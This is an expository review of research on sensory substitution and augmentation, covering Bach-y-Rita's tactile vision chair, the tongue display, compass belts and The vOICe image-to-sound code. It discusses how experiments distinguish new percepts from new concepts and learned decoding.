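# Learning to perceive through a new sense: sensory substitution, sensory augmentation and newly gained sight

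## What would count as learning a new percept or a new concept?

Sensory substitution delivers information that one sense normally gathers, such as sight, through another, such as touch or hearing. Engineers have built electronic devices to do this since the 1960s, mostly for blind users. The idea is older. Macpherson (2018), in *Sensory Substitution and Augmentation*, points out that Braille already brings written words to the fingertips, and that a white cane lets its user detect by touch the obstacles a sighted walker would see. With a typical electronic device, a blind person wears a small camera on the forehead and a grid of vibrating pins against the back or stomach. The pins that match the bright parts of the picture vibrate, so a white disc in front of the camera produces a disc of vibration on the skin. Another well-studied device, The vOICe, turns the camera image into sound.

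Sensory augmentation delivers information that no human sense normally gathers. The standard example is a belt with a compass and a ring of small motors, where the motor closest to magnetic north vibrates. A wearer who faces north feels the buzz at the front of her waist, and if she turns left, it moves to her right side. Bertram and Stafford (2016), in *Improving training for sensory augmentation using the science of expertise*, group substitution and augmentation devices together, partly because some researchers hold that even a substitution device gives its user an experience distinct from that of either sense involved.

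The remaining kind of case comes from surgery. A child born with dense cataracts grows up blind, and years later a surgeon removes the clouded lenses. The eye is an ordinary sensory channel (any route by which information about the world reaches a person), but this person has never used it to see shapes. Long before such operations were common, philosophers debated Molyneux's question of whether someone who gained sight this way would recognise by sight a shape they knew by touch.

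### Information, percept and concept

Someone who put on the compass belt this morning has been told that the buzz marks north. Asked to point north, she notices a vibration at her left hip, recalls the rule and points left. She may be right every time. Information about magnetic north now reaches her through her skin for the first time, and she has a useful new skill. But she is still working out the direction from the buzz rather than sensing it. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, compare this with reading a compass, where the needle is a symbol that takes some effort to interpret. Someone who hears a noise, by contrast, has an immediate impression of where it comes from.

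A percept is what a person perceives on a particular occasion, which differs from both the stimulus on the body and a conclusion reasoned from that stimulus. If, after some weeks, the wearer came up from an underground station and perceived which way north was before thinking about her hips or the motors, she would have a new kind of percept. Macpherson raises the same issue for substitution devices when she asks whether they produce new sensory experiences of objects or only new judgements about them.

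Unlike a percept, a perceptual concept is a lasting ability to recognise a property in new instances by perceiving it, and to use it in thought. The wearer would have one if she could tell by the belt that two streets in an unfamiliar town both run north, infer that they will not meet, and recognise the same orientation next week in a different town. A passing impression of direction that she could neither recognise again nor reason with would be only a percept.

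The wearer already had a concept of north from maps and geography lessons, so the belt may give her a new way of recognising a property she could already think about. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) point out that a user of The vOICe who learns to pick out a right angle by ear relies on knowing what a right angle is. Gaining a wholly new concept would mean coming to recognise, and reason about, a property that one previously could not think about. Most experiments don't test for this, because the experimenters choose cups, letters and angles that the participants already know.

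In 2005, Nagel and colleagues, the first team to test the belt, proposed four grades of success, which Kärcher and colleagues restated in *Sensory augmentation for the blind* (2012). In "weak integration", the signal improves performance on some tasks, though the user may have to attend to it. Our wearer is at this grade on her first morning. In "sub-cognitive integration", she takes in at least part of the signal without attending to it. In "strong integration", she cannot help processing the signal, so a false one would pull her off course even if she knew it was false. A "new modality" would be a new quality of perception, perhaps hard to describe to anyone who has not had it. The scale is useful, but it tracks progress from information towards percepts, so a person could reach the top without acquiring a new concept.

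### Five marks, and what each can show

Test scores alone do not distinguish these achievements. Witzel and colleagues complain that most of the evidence comes from narrow discrimination tasks with only a few stimuli. A participant can do well on those tasks by memorising which buzz or sound goes with which shape. Five further criteria help, though all have gaps.

Testing users on untrained stimuli helps show whether they have only memorised the training pairings. Users who have learned twenty pairings by heart should find the twenty-first object as hard as the first, whereas users who have grasped the code should recognise it at once. Of the marks of learning, generalisation bears most directly on concepts, since recognising new instances is part of having a perceptual concept. It is much weaker evidence of a new percept, because the belt wearer can apply her rule correctly in a town she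 has never visited, whether or not she has a new percept. Deroy and Auvray add a second worry, based on an experiment by Kim and Zatorre in which users identified new objects faster when the objects belonged to categories they had trained on. Some of what looks like perceptual generalisation may therefore be general knowledge about kinds of object. As of 2012 Deroy and Auvray knew of no test with thoroughly arbitrary stimuli, about which users would have had no prior knowledge.

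Distal attribution is the perception of a signal as coming from an object out in the world rather than from the stimulated skin or ear. A person using a white cane, for example, feels the kerb at the tip of the cane, although the pressure is in the hand. In *There is something out there*, Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005) argued that distal attribution involves noticing that the signal changes with one's own movements, taking it to come from an outside object, and placing that object in a space where it could be elsewhere. They put a hidden camera and headphones on sixty blindfolded students, told them nothing about the device, and had most of them move about or handle a glowing object in a dark room while software turned the image into sound. The students then scored seven explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10. Those whose movements controlled the sound gave an average of 5.3 to explanations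 that involved a link between movement and sound, and 1.4 to those that did not. Twelve controls, who heard recordings from earlier sessions, showed the reverse pattern (2.3 and 6.7). The true explanation never scored highest; the favourite, at 6.4, was that sensors converted the positions of the head and hand directly into sound, with no object involved.

So people pick up the link between movement and signal fairly readily, but the object and the space less easily, at least without instruction. Even a high score for "there is an object" would have been inconclusive, because a participant can infer that something is out there without its seeming to be out there. Nor is distal attribution a sign of rich perception. Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016) note that it can arise with a single vibrating element on the skin, which cannot convey a shape at one touch. This mark is also hard to apply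 to north, which is a direction with no object at the far end. The nearest equivalent would be for the wearer to become aware of how the streets lie and to stop noticing her waist.

Automaticity is processing that happens without effort or intention, even when the task does not call for it. In the Stroop effect, the classic demonstration, literate adults are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because they cannot help reading the word. Witzel and colleagues built tests on the same principle for a head-worn compass that signals north by sound. In one, they rotated the code by a quarter turn, which should disrupt anyone who had come to use the old code automatically. In another, they gave blindfolded walkers a false signal, told them to ignore it, and checked whether their paths still bent. After about five days of training, the ten participants did not reach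 the degree of automaticity that the researchers would expect of perception.

They note that passing the automaticity test would not have shown that users perceive through the device. If genuine perception is always highly automatic, a user who lacks automaticity is not perceiving through the device. But a user who has it may not be perceiving either, because reading is also automatic, and nobody thinks that a fluent reader perceives a word's meaning in the way she perceives its colour. Deroy and Auvray take reading as their model for substitution devices in general, so on their view a user could become fast and effortless and still be decoding. A lack of automaticity is therefore better evidence against a percept than automaticity is for one, though this depends on the assumption that genuine perception is always highly automatic.

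Cue combination is the merging of two signals about one property into an estimate more precise than either gives alone. There is a standard for how good the merged estimate can be. If two cues have independent errors with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the best strategy is to average them, giving each a weight in inverse proportion to its variance, and the result has variance

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

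Combining two cues that each have a typical error of 10 centimetres would reduce the error to about 7. Someone who relied on the better cue, or switched between the two, could not get the error below 10. An improvement beyond the best single cue is therefore good evidence that the person treats the new signal and the old one as information about the same thing. Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, found such an improvement in adults after two hours of training with a sound that signalled distance much as an echo does.

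A gain in precision does not establish that two signals merge in perception, since a ship's navigator who averages two instrument readings on paper gets the same benefit. A stricter test is mandatory fusion, in which a person can no longer help merging the two signals. According to *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2025), this can happen with highly familiar signals but need not with newly learned ones. In *Multisensory perception and decision-making with a new sensory skill* (Negen, Bird and colleagues, 2023), twelve of fourteen participants learned to use an auditory distance cue. The cue sped up their decisions, remained largely usable during a simultaneous memory task, and combined with vision, though with less benefit than the formula allows. It therefore met some standards of automaticity but not the strictest, mandatory fusion.

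A reported change in experience is the only mark that directly addresses what using the device is like. The philosophical paper *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* recounts that early users of the vibrating grid spontaneously located what they sensed in front of the camera, away from the pins on their backs. A study of new percepts can hardly ignore such remarks, but they are easy to over-read. Deroy and Auvray observe that one of the most quoted accounts in the philosophical literature came from a user who was himself a philosophy student, and that questionnaires can nudge participants towards saying what they think the experimenter hopes to hear. If the belt wearer says "I can feel where north is", she may be describing a percept or a rule she now applies with great confidence. Nardini and colleagues try to learn more through detailed interviews about single moments of use. In their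 first data, people who received a familiar and a new cue together often attended to one and then the other, and after training some experienced the two as merged. Such reports are stronger evidence when behaviour changes at the same time.

### Why the participants' histories matter

The same result can mean different things in different people. Studies test people who were born blind, people who lost their sight later, and sighted people wearing blindfolds. Researchers often add an "early blind" group, but their definitions vary. The brain-imaging study *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* required participants to have been totally blind since before the age of two and to have no memory of seeing, and only six such volunteers completed it. Much of the evidence comes from blindfolded students, partly because they are much easier to find.

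A blind person may do badly at a spatial task because she has no access to visual information now, or because she had none while her brain was developing. To separate these explanations, Chebat, Maidenbaum and Amedi (2015), in *Navigation Using Sensory Substitution in Real and Virtual Mazes*, compared the groups using a device that turns distance into sound and vibration. If people born blind can match sighted people once they have the device, the lack of current access was the main cause of the difficulty.

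Sighted people can draw on their visual knowledge when they use a sensory substitution device, an advantage that has little to do with learning to perceive in a new way. The vOICe plays an image as sound from left to right, with higher pitch for higher positions. A blindfolded student who hears a rising tone can picture a line sloping upwards and then recognise the picture. She has translated the sound into an old kind of percept, or an imagined one. Somebody who went blind at thirty can do the same from memory. A person blind from birth has no remembered sights to translate into, and so has to get from sound to shape in some other way.

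*Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, a systematic review that includes eleven studies with substitution devices, concludes that people born blind can still build spatial images from sound and touch. But they lack visual memories, such as the look of a colour. Striking testimony from device users therefore needs careful interpretation. One user of The vOICe exclaimed "It is sight!", but Kristjánsson and colleagues (2016), in *Designing sensory-substitution devices*, stress that this user had seen normally for years, and that someone born blind might have no such experience. Revived memories of sight would explain the remark about as well as a new percept would.

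People who gain sight by surgery may have no visual memories, and their eyes begin to deliver patterns only after a sensitive period, a stretch of early life in which experience shapes an ability more strongly than it can later. If such a person fails to recognise a face, the cause may be lack of practice or lasting damage from years without visual input. The second explanation doesn't apply to a healthy adult learning to use a new belt.

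People also differ in their prior concepts, as in this example from the belt studies. Kärcher and colleagues trained a 48-year-old man who had been completely blind for fifteen years and understood compass directions well. They contrast him with a participant in an earlier, unpublished study who was blind from birth and had never navigated a large environment by sight. That participant could use the belt's signal only after an extensive explanation of north, south, east and west. The participant learned the concept through words first, and the vibration took its meaning from that concept.

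## What can people learn to perceive through the skin?

In the 1960s the physician Paul Bach-y-Rita and several colleagues in San Francisco built a machine that turned television pictures into patterns of touch. They described it in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969) as a practical aid for blind people and a way to study how the nervous system handles incoming information. White, Saunders and colleagues reported in *Seeing with the skin* (1970) what more than eighty people could do with it.

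### A television picture on the back

The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 small vibrators in a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns. The vibrators were 12 millimetres apart and covered a square about 25 centimetres across. The user turned two wheels to aim a television camera, which stood on a tripod in front of the chair. A vibrator buzzed 60 times a second when its patch of the picture was lit and otherwise stayed still, so the picture had no greys. When the user swung the camera to the right, the image slid to the left across the grid.

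The same 400 points appeared as dots on an oscilloscope. This let the experimenters see what the user was feeling and later show sighted people the same coarse picture.

Twenty-five of the participants were blind from birth, five had lost their sight later in childhood, and over fifty were sighted and wore blindfolds in the chair. With almost no practice, participants could steer the camera until a white disc was in the middle of the grid, follow a moving stripe with a hand, and say which way a diagonal line leaned. Blind and sighted people did about equally well.

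Participants who had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart with a fixed camera and no correction were still near chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. Letting them pan the camera across the figure as well helped more, and by the third block of 18 trials they got every answer right in a second or less. Beginners tended to sweep the camera so that the figure moved into and out of the picture, and White and colleagues suspected that they were attending to how its leading edge changed. An upright square first appears as a tall line, whereas a circle first appears as a point and then widens. Someone could tell three familiar shapes apart this way without ever perceiving a whole shape at once.

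White and colleagues then compared six experienced blind users with six sighted people who looked at the dots on the oscilloscope. The two groups first judged whether stripes ran vertically or horizontally. Together they made one mistake in 480 judgements, and the blind users took 1.2 seconds against the sighted group's 1.1. Neither group moved the camera much. The next task used a photograph of a checkerboard that sloped steeply away from the viewer, and participants had to say whether the top, bottom, left or right edge was farthest. The blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds; the sighted group was right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds. The blind users easily found the axis of the tilt, but they had difficulty deciding which edge was near and which was far, and they all scanned with the camera to work that out.

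White and colleagues blamed the clumsy wheels for most of the delay. They also concluded that the coarse display limited people more than the skin did. The results with stripes support this conclusion, but the checkerboard results fit it less well, because the sighted group had the same 400 points and still scored fourteen percentage points higher.

Seven people, all blind from birth, each spent more than 40 hours in the chair. They practised on about 25 ordinary things, such as a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. At first, a new object could take up to 15 minutes of scanning, but by its fifth appearance users could often name it within 10 seconds. They also needed less and less time to recognise objects that were new to them. Memorising which pattern went with which name would not have made them faster with new objects, so they had learned something general about how to explore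 with the device. But the experimenters had picked these seven for intensive study partly because they were good at it, so the results show what able users can achieve and are only weak evidence of what the average blind person could.

Donald Hebb's theory gave psychologists of the time reason to find this surprising. He had argued that people learn to see shapes slowly, as repeated experience builds up networks of cells in the brain. If so, people who had never seen should have needed far longer than sighted people to make sense of a camera image on the back. James Gibson's theory predicted the result better. He held that perceivers pick up relations and regularities in the pattern of stimulation by exploring. If the pattern on the skin preserved the relations in the picture, and users could move the camera, learning should be fairly easy. Blind users did sometimes lack knowledge that sighted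 users already had. For example, some had never learned the shapes of printed letters, and they had to handle cut-out letters before they could learn to identify them through the chair.

### Depth from a flat pattern

The grid was flat, but experienced users could identify objects on a table and describe their layout, even when one object partly hid another. They made use of the camera's position. It pointed down at the table from a low angle, so objects farther back appeared higher on the grid. Scadden (1971), in *Perception of patterned vibratory stimulation*, a dissertation on the same system, found that users blind from birth could also judge depth from converging lines, changes in size, and the way a texture becomes finer with distance. Sighted people rely on these cues when they look at a photograph, but the cues have no close counterpart in ordinary touch. A cup, for example, does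 not feel smaller at arm's length than near the chest.

The best-known story about the device involves the size cue. An object that spans five rows of vibrators at two metres from the camera spans about ten at one metre. One of the experienced blind users was a psychologist who had taught this relationship to introductory classes for several years. One day in the chair, he felt an image grow as an object approached the camera, and he suddenly perceived the relationship he had been teaching. White and colleagues call it a genuine "aha" experience. In the terms set out earlier, he already had the information and could reason with it, and now he also had a percept of it. Whether he gained a new concept too is a harder question. White and colleagues do not say what he could do afterwards that he couldn't do before, but they say they found the same kind of evidence in other users.

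Some of the users' behaviour is harder to explain as conscious reasoning than their descriptions are. When someone moved the camera's zoom lever and the image suddenly expanded, users sometimes ducked their heads, startled. A rapidly expanding image normally means that something is about to hit you, and people usually duck without working that out first. But a sudden burst of vibration across the back might startle anyone. White and colleagues mention no comparison with an equally abrupt burst that did not expand, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

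They also put two upright white rods on a slowly rotating turntable. In a flat picture, the rods appear as two stripes that move together and apart. Some sighted participants said without prompting, when they first felt this pattern, that it was turning in depth. The blind users came to feel this too after about an hour of practice with two linked turntables. They turned one by hand and felt through the camera how an object on the other changed. White and colleagues stress how alike the blind and sighted groups were, which was true on most tasks, but here the sighted participants may have had an advantage because they had seen things rotate before.

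Scadden also reports two illusions. When two lights a short distance apart flashed alternately, users of the chair perceived one spot moving back and forth, as people do when they watch such lights. When a rotating striped drum stopped, it seemed to them to turn the other way. A user who was decoding the vibrations by a rule would have no reason to report backward motion from a stationary drum. The illusions are therefore good signs that users perceived motion, but they don't show where users perceived it. Scadden notes that an earlier researcher had produced the first illusion with only two vibrators on a person's chest.

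### Where the device fell short

Users recognised things by their outlines long before they could make out the details inside them. Some could detect facial features in a photograph or folds in cloth only many hours later. But people varied a great deal. One participant found a hole in an object during the first session and described its shape correctly.

When White and colleagues switched off half the grid, people's ability to detect small inner details hardly changed, which suggests that adding more vibrators would not help much. Scadden suspected that the difficulty came from the skin and nervous system, where strong stimulation at one point can mask or suppress the response to its neighbours. A small gap in the middle of a large buzzing area would then be hard to feel however closely the vibrators were packed. This explanation fits the half-grid result better than a shortage of vibrators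 does. Scadden also found that blind users of the chair were consistently slower and less accurate at recognising forms than sighted people using their eyes, and he attributed the slowness mainly to having to move the camera by hand.

Later versions had between 100 and 1,032 points. In *Seeing with the Brain*, their developers Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) report that users could judge the speed and direction of a ball well enough to bat it with over 95% accuracy as it rolled off the edge of a table. They also report that a blind worker did inspection and assembly work on an electronics production line by pressing his abdomen against a 100-point grid, which received its picture from a camera fitted in place of a microscope's eyepiece. Both tasks were narrow, and the users knew what sort of thing to expect.

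Bach-y-Rita and colleagues write that experienced blind users could perceive faces and printed pictures but were very disappointed when these did not bring the feelings they had hoped for. The face of a wife or girlfriend conveyed no affection, and the experience was unpleasant. The researchers compare this to swear words in a language learned as an adult, which a person can understand without feeling their force. They think emotional responses might develop with long use, and they mention a blind infant who smiled on recognising a toy through the device and a ten-year-old who was enchanted by the flicker of a candle. The children may have responded differently because they were young or because toys and candles are easier to enjoy than a coarse picture of a face.

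### From the back to the room

White and colleagues' participants talked about feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but about objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Attributing the sensations to outside objects in this way is called distal attribution, and it is the finding that has most interested philosophers.

Consistent with these reports, nobody noticed a gap in the chair's grid of vibrators. The vibrators were in four blocks, and the gap down the middle was at least twice as wide as the spacing elsewhere. A stripe crossing the grid seemed to move smoothly, although it had to jump farther across the skin at the centre. People's perception matched the camera's picture, which had no gap. However, people are poor at judging small distances on their backs, which may partly explain why the movement seemed smooth.

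Gerard Guarniero, a philosophy student who was blind from birth, published two accounts of learning to use the system, in 1974 and 1977. He felt the vibrations on his back at first, but soon after he learned to scan with the camera they no longer seemed to be there, and he became less and less aware of the pins. The objects he perceived at that stage had a top, a bottom and two sides but no depth. They lay in an orderly flat space, and he could not say exactly where that space was. Deroy and Auvray urge caution about testimony from a philosophically trained user, and that caution applies to him. Still, his description is more informative than the usual summary, in which sensations jump from the skin to the world, because he reports that the sensations left his back before he could place the objects anywhere in particular in the room.

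To explain why steering the camera matters so much, White and colleagues proposed that people attribute a signal to a stable outside world if, and only if, it shifts in exact step with their own movements of the sensor. A later experiment by Auvray and colleagues suggests that the "if" half is too strong, because students grasped the link between movement and sound more readily than the idea of an outside object. The "only if" half is the subject of a longer dispute.

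The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë defended a version of it in 2003. As Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, explains, they hold that users must master a new set of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. In ordinary touch, squeezing a sponge produces one sequence of sensations and squeezing dry clay another. With the camera, the pattern grows as you approach an object, shrinks as you back away, and slides left as you pan right. Those regularities belong to vision. On Hurley and Noë's view, a person learns them by acting, and someone who only sits and receives the vibrations never gets the practical knowledge that perceiving through the device requires. (They also hold that this knowledge makes the experience visual in character, which is a separate claim.)

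Briscoe thinks that movement matters for another reason. He treats distal attribution as the answer to a problem about causes. A pattern of vibration arrives at the skin, and the brain has to settle, without any conscious reasoning, on the likeliest source. For touch the usual answer is that something is pressing against the body. Briscoe sets out the argument in words, but a line of probability makes it easier to follow. Let $C$ be the hypothesis of contact, $D$ the hypothesis of a distant scene, $s$ the vibrations and $m$ the user's movements of the camera. Then

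$$\frac{P(D \mid s, m)}{P(C \mid s, m)} = \frac{P(s \mid D, m)}{P(s \mid C, m)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(C)}.$$

The last fraction is very small, since vibrations on the back nearly always come from something touching it. If the user never moves the camera, the vibrations are about as likely to occur under contact as under a distant scene, so contact remains the more probable explanation. If the pattern slides when the user turns a wheel on the tripod and returns when the user turns it back, contact becomes a poor explanation, because objects pressing on the back don't usually move when someone turns that wheel. After enough of these turns, the distant scene becomes more probable.

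The user also needs to know where the camera is pointing. Height in the picture, overlap and looming indicate where things are relative to the lens. To locate a cup in front of her body, the user must combine this information with the camera's position relative to her body. If she moves the camera herself, she gets its position from the felt posture of her arms or head and from the commands she sends to her muscles. Briscoe points out that she could in principle get the camera's position some other way.

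The two accounts have different implications when somebody else moves the camera but the user always knows where it points. Briscoe's view allows her to perceive objects out in the room, whereas Hurley and Noë's view implies that she can't learn to do so, because she has not been acting. The early experiments don't help decide between them. Scadden writes that people discriminate shapes less well when someone else handles the camera, but those users lacked both control and knowledge of the camera's direction, so both accounts predict the result.

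Briscoe looks for support in experiments with prisms that shift everything the wearer sees to one side. Richard Held and Alan Hein found that people adapted to the shift if they moved their own hand while watching it, but not if an experimenter moved the hand for them. That seemed to show that self-produced movement was essential. Later researchers found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, and even when they kept still, as long as the conflict between where they saw the limb and where they felt it was obvious enough. On this reading, active movement helps because people sense a limb's position more accurately when they move it themselves. The parallel is suggestive, but prism wearers are adjusting a sense through which they already perceive a world outside them, while users of the chair must first learn to perceive that world through the skin.

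### One sensor and one motor

Siegle and Warren (2010), in *Distal attribution and distance perception in sensory substitution*, studied the question with a much simpler device. It had one light sensor on the user's index finger and one small motor on their back, which vibrated whenever the finger pointed at a light. Loomis and colleagues base their point about a single vibrating element on this experiment.

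Such a signal doesn't indicate distance by itself, so the user has to combine it with the position of the arm. Suppose you point straight at a light, then move your finger 20 centimetres to the side. The light is a metre away if you must turn your finger about 11 degrees to find it again, and two metres away if you must turn it only about 6 degrees. You could try to work out the distance by attending to your joints, or sweep your arm about and attend to the light.

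Siegle and Warren compared these two approaches. Their earlier presentation, *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution* (2007), describes the procedure, with 31 sighted participants. Each sat blindfolded and explored with the finger for two minutes while a fluorescent light stood somewhere along a 1.93-metre track. The experimenters then removed the light, and the participant, now able to see, steered a remote-controlled marker to where it had been. Each person did this 60 times over two sessions and never learned how accurate the answers were. The experimenters told 11 people to concentrate on things like the angle of the arm and told the other 20 to ignore these things, which encouraged them to attend to the light itself.

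The people who attended to the light became more accurate with practice, while those who attended to their arms did not improve in the same way. Participants who said that the light felt more solid tended to make smaller errors, and those who reported paying more attention to their arms tended to make larger ones. If people judged distance with the device by consciously working out where the light must be, the instruction to monitor the arm should have helped. The correlation with solidity is weaker evidence, because success at the task could have made the light feel more solid.

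The experimenters then had eleven people move the sensor to the other hand and nine turn their bodies by 90 degrees. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly. Siegle and Warren took this as evidence against the idea that users had learned a particular set of sensorimotor contingencies, since the link between arm angle and distance was now different. In their view, moving the arm lets the user pick out what stays constant, the position of the light, from vibrations that come and go. Briscoe adopts this reading and calls his own account a version of it.

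Hurley and Noë's supporters can reasonably reply that the motor vibrates when the finger lines up with the light, with either hand and in any body position. If users master that rule, the skill should transfer. The small groups also make it hard to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. And because all the participants moved their own arms, the experiment did not separate acting from knowing where the sensor points. An experimenter could separate them by moving a participant's relaxed arm, which would largely preserve the feeling of its position. Siegle and Warren's results are strong evidence against conscious calculation or a memorised table of arm angles, but they only modestly favour Briscoe's view over Hurley and Noë's.

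The amount of practice may matter too. *The Unfolding Space Glove* describes a glove that conveys the layout of nearby space through vibrations. After two hours of wear, users' remarks gave no sign of distal attribution, though the users did closely connect the vibrations with places and movements. The paper notes that participants in Bach-y-Rita's early studies had 20 to 40 hours of training, and that one had 150.

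### The tongue display

The early grids on the back were built into a dental chair, so people could not use them while walking around. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues turned to the tongue, which is very sensitive and always wet, so a weak current passes into it easily. It needs only about 3% of the voltage that a fingertip does. The version they described in 2003 was a thin plastic strip with 144 gold-plated electrodes in a 12 by 12 grid, spaced 2.34 millimetres apart. The strip lay on top of the tongue, and a flat cable connected it to a control box outside the mouth. Each active electrode delivered 50 short bursts of electrical pulses a second. Unlike the early grids, the tongue display could present shades of grey. Users could adjust the strength of the current from place to place, because the back and sides of the tongue are less sensitive than the front and middle.

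With 144 points, this display had a coarser grid than the chair, but its hardware could be made small. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues imagined a camera hidden in a pair of glasses that would send its picture by radio to a dental retainer. Deroy and Auvray cite an estimate that people need about eight hours of training to perform reasonably well with the tongue display. A commercial descendant, the BrainPort V100, has a camera on a pair of glasses and roughly 400 electrodes. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed its sale in 2015 for use alongside a cane or guide dog. The agency reported that 69% of the 74 people who completed a year of training with the device passed an object recognition test.

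That is useful, but it falls well short of replacing sight. Loomis and colleagues concluded in 2016 that decades of research had not produced a general-purpose device for turning vision into touch or sound that was robust and reliable enough for everyday life.

White and colleagues were confident that a device should send a whole picture. They argued that perception works best with plenty of information, and that engineers who reduce the world to a few distinct signals force the user to decode them one at a time. Some recent designers send less. In *Coding visuo-spatial information in a vibrotactile belt*, Feldmann, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Warren, use patterns of vibration around the waist to convey the direction of things relative to the body. In *Auditory and tactile frequency mapping for visual distance perception*, Jiang, Rossiter and Kent (2025) object that many devices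 supply abundant and accurate information but neglect how the senses naturally relate to one another. They asked people to match frequencies of vibration and sound to distances they could see, from 1 to 12 metres, so that a future device could signal distance in a way users find intuitive from the start.

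## What can people learn to recognise from images turned into sound?

Jiang and colleagues want future devices to use a code that feels natural from the start. When the engineer Peter Meijer designed The vOICe, which turns camera pictures into sound, he instead tried to preserve as much of the picture as human hearing might be able to handle (Meijer, 1992, *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations*). He left the question of how much listeners could recover to later experiments.

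### How a picture becomes a sound

Meijer's prototype captured a still picture from a video camera and divided it into 64 rows and 64 columns, with 16 shades of grey. It then played the columns one at a time from left to right. Each row had its own pitch, from low at the bottom to high at the top, and brighter pixels sounded louder. Each scan took 1.05 seconds, and a click marked the start of the next. Researchers call the sound of one complete picture a soundscape.

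To write this as a formula, number the rows $i = 1, \dots, M$ from the bottom and the columns $j = 1, \dots, N$ from the left. Let $p_{ij}$ be the brightness of a pixel, $f_i$ the frequency of its row, and $T$ the duration of the scan. Column $j$ plays from time $(j-1)T/N$ to time $jT/N$, and during that interval the sound wave is

$$s(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij}\,\sin(2\pi f_i t + \varphi_i),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the point in its cycle at which each wave starts. A black pixel has a brightness of zero and adds nothing. If 30 of the 64 pixels in a column are black, the listener hears the other 34 notes at once, which IEEE Spectrum's *sight for sore ears* likens to a rather dissonant chord.

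The frequencies ran from 500 to 5,000 hertz. Meijer first spaced them equally, about 71 hertz apart, but this produced an annoying extra tone at roughly that frequency. It also suited the ear badly, because people hear small differences in frequency more easily among low notes than among high ones. He got better results by making each row higher than the one below it by a constant ratio:

$$f_i = 500 \times 10^{(i-1)/(M-1)} \text{ hertz}.$$

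With 64 rows, each note is about 3.7% higher than the one below, or a little over half a semitone.

In a picture with four rows and four columns, the formula gives the rows frequencies of 500, 1,077, 2,321 and 5,000 hertz, from bottom to top. If the picture is black except for a bright diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, only the bottom pixel is bright in the first column, so the listener hears 500 hertz for about a quarter of a second. The note then jumps to 1,077, 2,321 and finally 5,000 hertz. In the full-sized picture, the diagonal becomes 64 steps of 16 milliseconds each, which blend into a smooth glide that climbs a little over three octaves. A horizontal line becomes one steady note that lasts the whole second, a vertical line becomes a very short burst of all 64 notes, and a large X becomes one rising and one falling glide that cross halfway through.

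The code can't carry unlimited detail, because a very short tone has no sharply defined pitch. Meijer estimated that if each column lasts $T/N$ seconds, neighbouring rows need to be about $2N/T$ hertz apart. If the rows are equally spaced over a bandwidth of $B$ hertz, their spacing is $B/(M-1)$, so the picture has to satisfy

$$(M-1)\,N \le \frac{BT}{2}.$$

With a bandwidth of 5,000 hertz and a scan of one second, a square picture can have at most 50 rows and 50 columns. The prototype's 64 rows were slightly too many, and neighbouring notes were barely separable at the normal speed. Doubling the scan time separated them clearly, but each picture then took two seconds. Meijer preferred about one second because everyday events, such as someone opening a door or picking up a cup, take a few seconds.

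He was also unsure how many simultaneous notes people can tell apart. Some hearing measurements suggested 20 to 30, while those using a single, slowly changing tone suggested hundreds.

To check whether the sound preserved the information in the image, Meijer recorded the soundscapes of a human face and a parked car and had a computer turn them back into images. The images were recognisable, so the information was in the sound, but a computer analysing frequencies can extract details that a person may not be able to hear. Meijer wrote that he had established only technical feasibility. He called for tests with blind children and adults that would distinguish between people blind from birth and those who had lost their sight later.

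### Learning a code or memorising pairs

Sighted people can use the code almost as soon as someone explains it. In the first of two experiments, Kim and Zatorre (2008) compared people who had trained briefly with people who had only been told the conversion rules. Both groups scored above chance, and their scores did not differ. Like the belt wearer on her first morning, someone who knows that high notes mean high positions can work out a shape from its sound without having learned to perceive anything new.

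In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound*, Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn a code for themselves and whether it had to be Meijer's. They randomly assigned 60 sighted adults, aged 18 to 27, to three groups. One group heard soundscapes in the standard code. For the second group, the researchers swapped the axes, so that pitch rose from left to right and the scan ran from top to bottom. A horizontal line became a short burst of many notes instead of one long note, and the rising diagonal in the example above became a falling glide. For the control group, they gave each picture its own single tone, chosen at random.

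The researchers told the two groups with structured codes that duration and pitch encoded the images, but not how. The 39 images were simple black-and-white letters and shapes in 12 families, such as a letter E in four orientations. Each participant learned six families in under half an hour. They heard a sound, tried to picture the shape, and saw it two seconds later. In short quizzes along the way, they had up to three attempts and then received the correct answer.

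In the final test, participants heard familiar soundscapes and about 20 new ones, and for each one chose from five pictures without feedback. Across all three groups, they were right 60% of the time for familiar shapes and 30% for new ones. Random guessing would give 20%.

The results for new shapes matter most, because memorising pairs doesn't help with them. Both groups with structured codes scored above chance (20%), while the control group scored significantly below it. People would be expected to score below chance if they had memorised pairs and, on hearing an unfamiliar tone, chose the learned picture whose tone seemed closest.

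The results that Kucinkas and colleagues report for each group include these:

| | Standard code | Swapped axes | Arbitrary tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on first attempt in training quizzes | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| Accuracy on new shapes, against 20% chance | Above | Above | Below |
| Extra time needed for new shapes | 2.53 s | 3.05 s | 0.83 s |
| Said they could draw what they heard | 65% | 79% | 29% |

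The overall figure of 30% includes the control group, so it understates how well the other two groups did with new shapes. Without the control group, the average works out to between about 35% and 45%. The two groups had learned part of a code in half an hour, but they still got most of the new shapes wrong.

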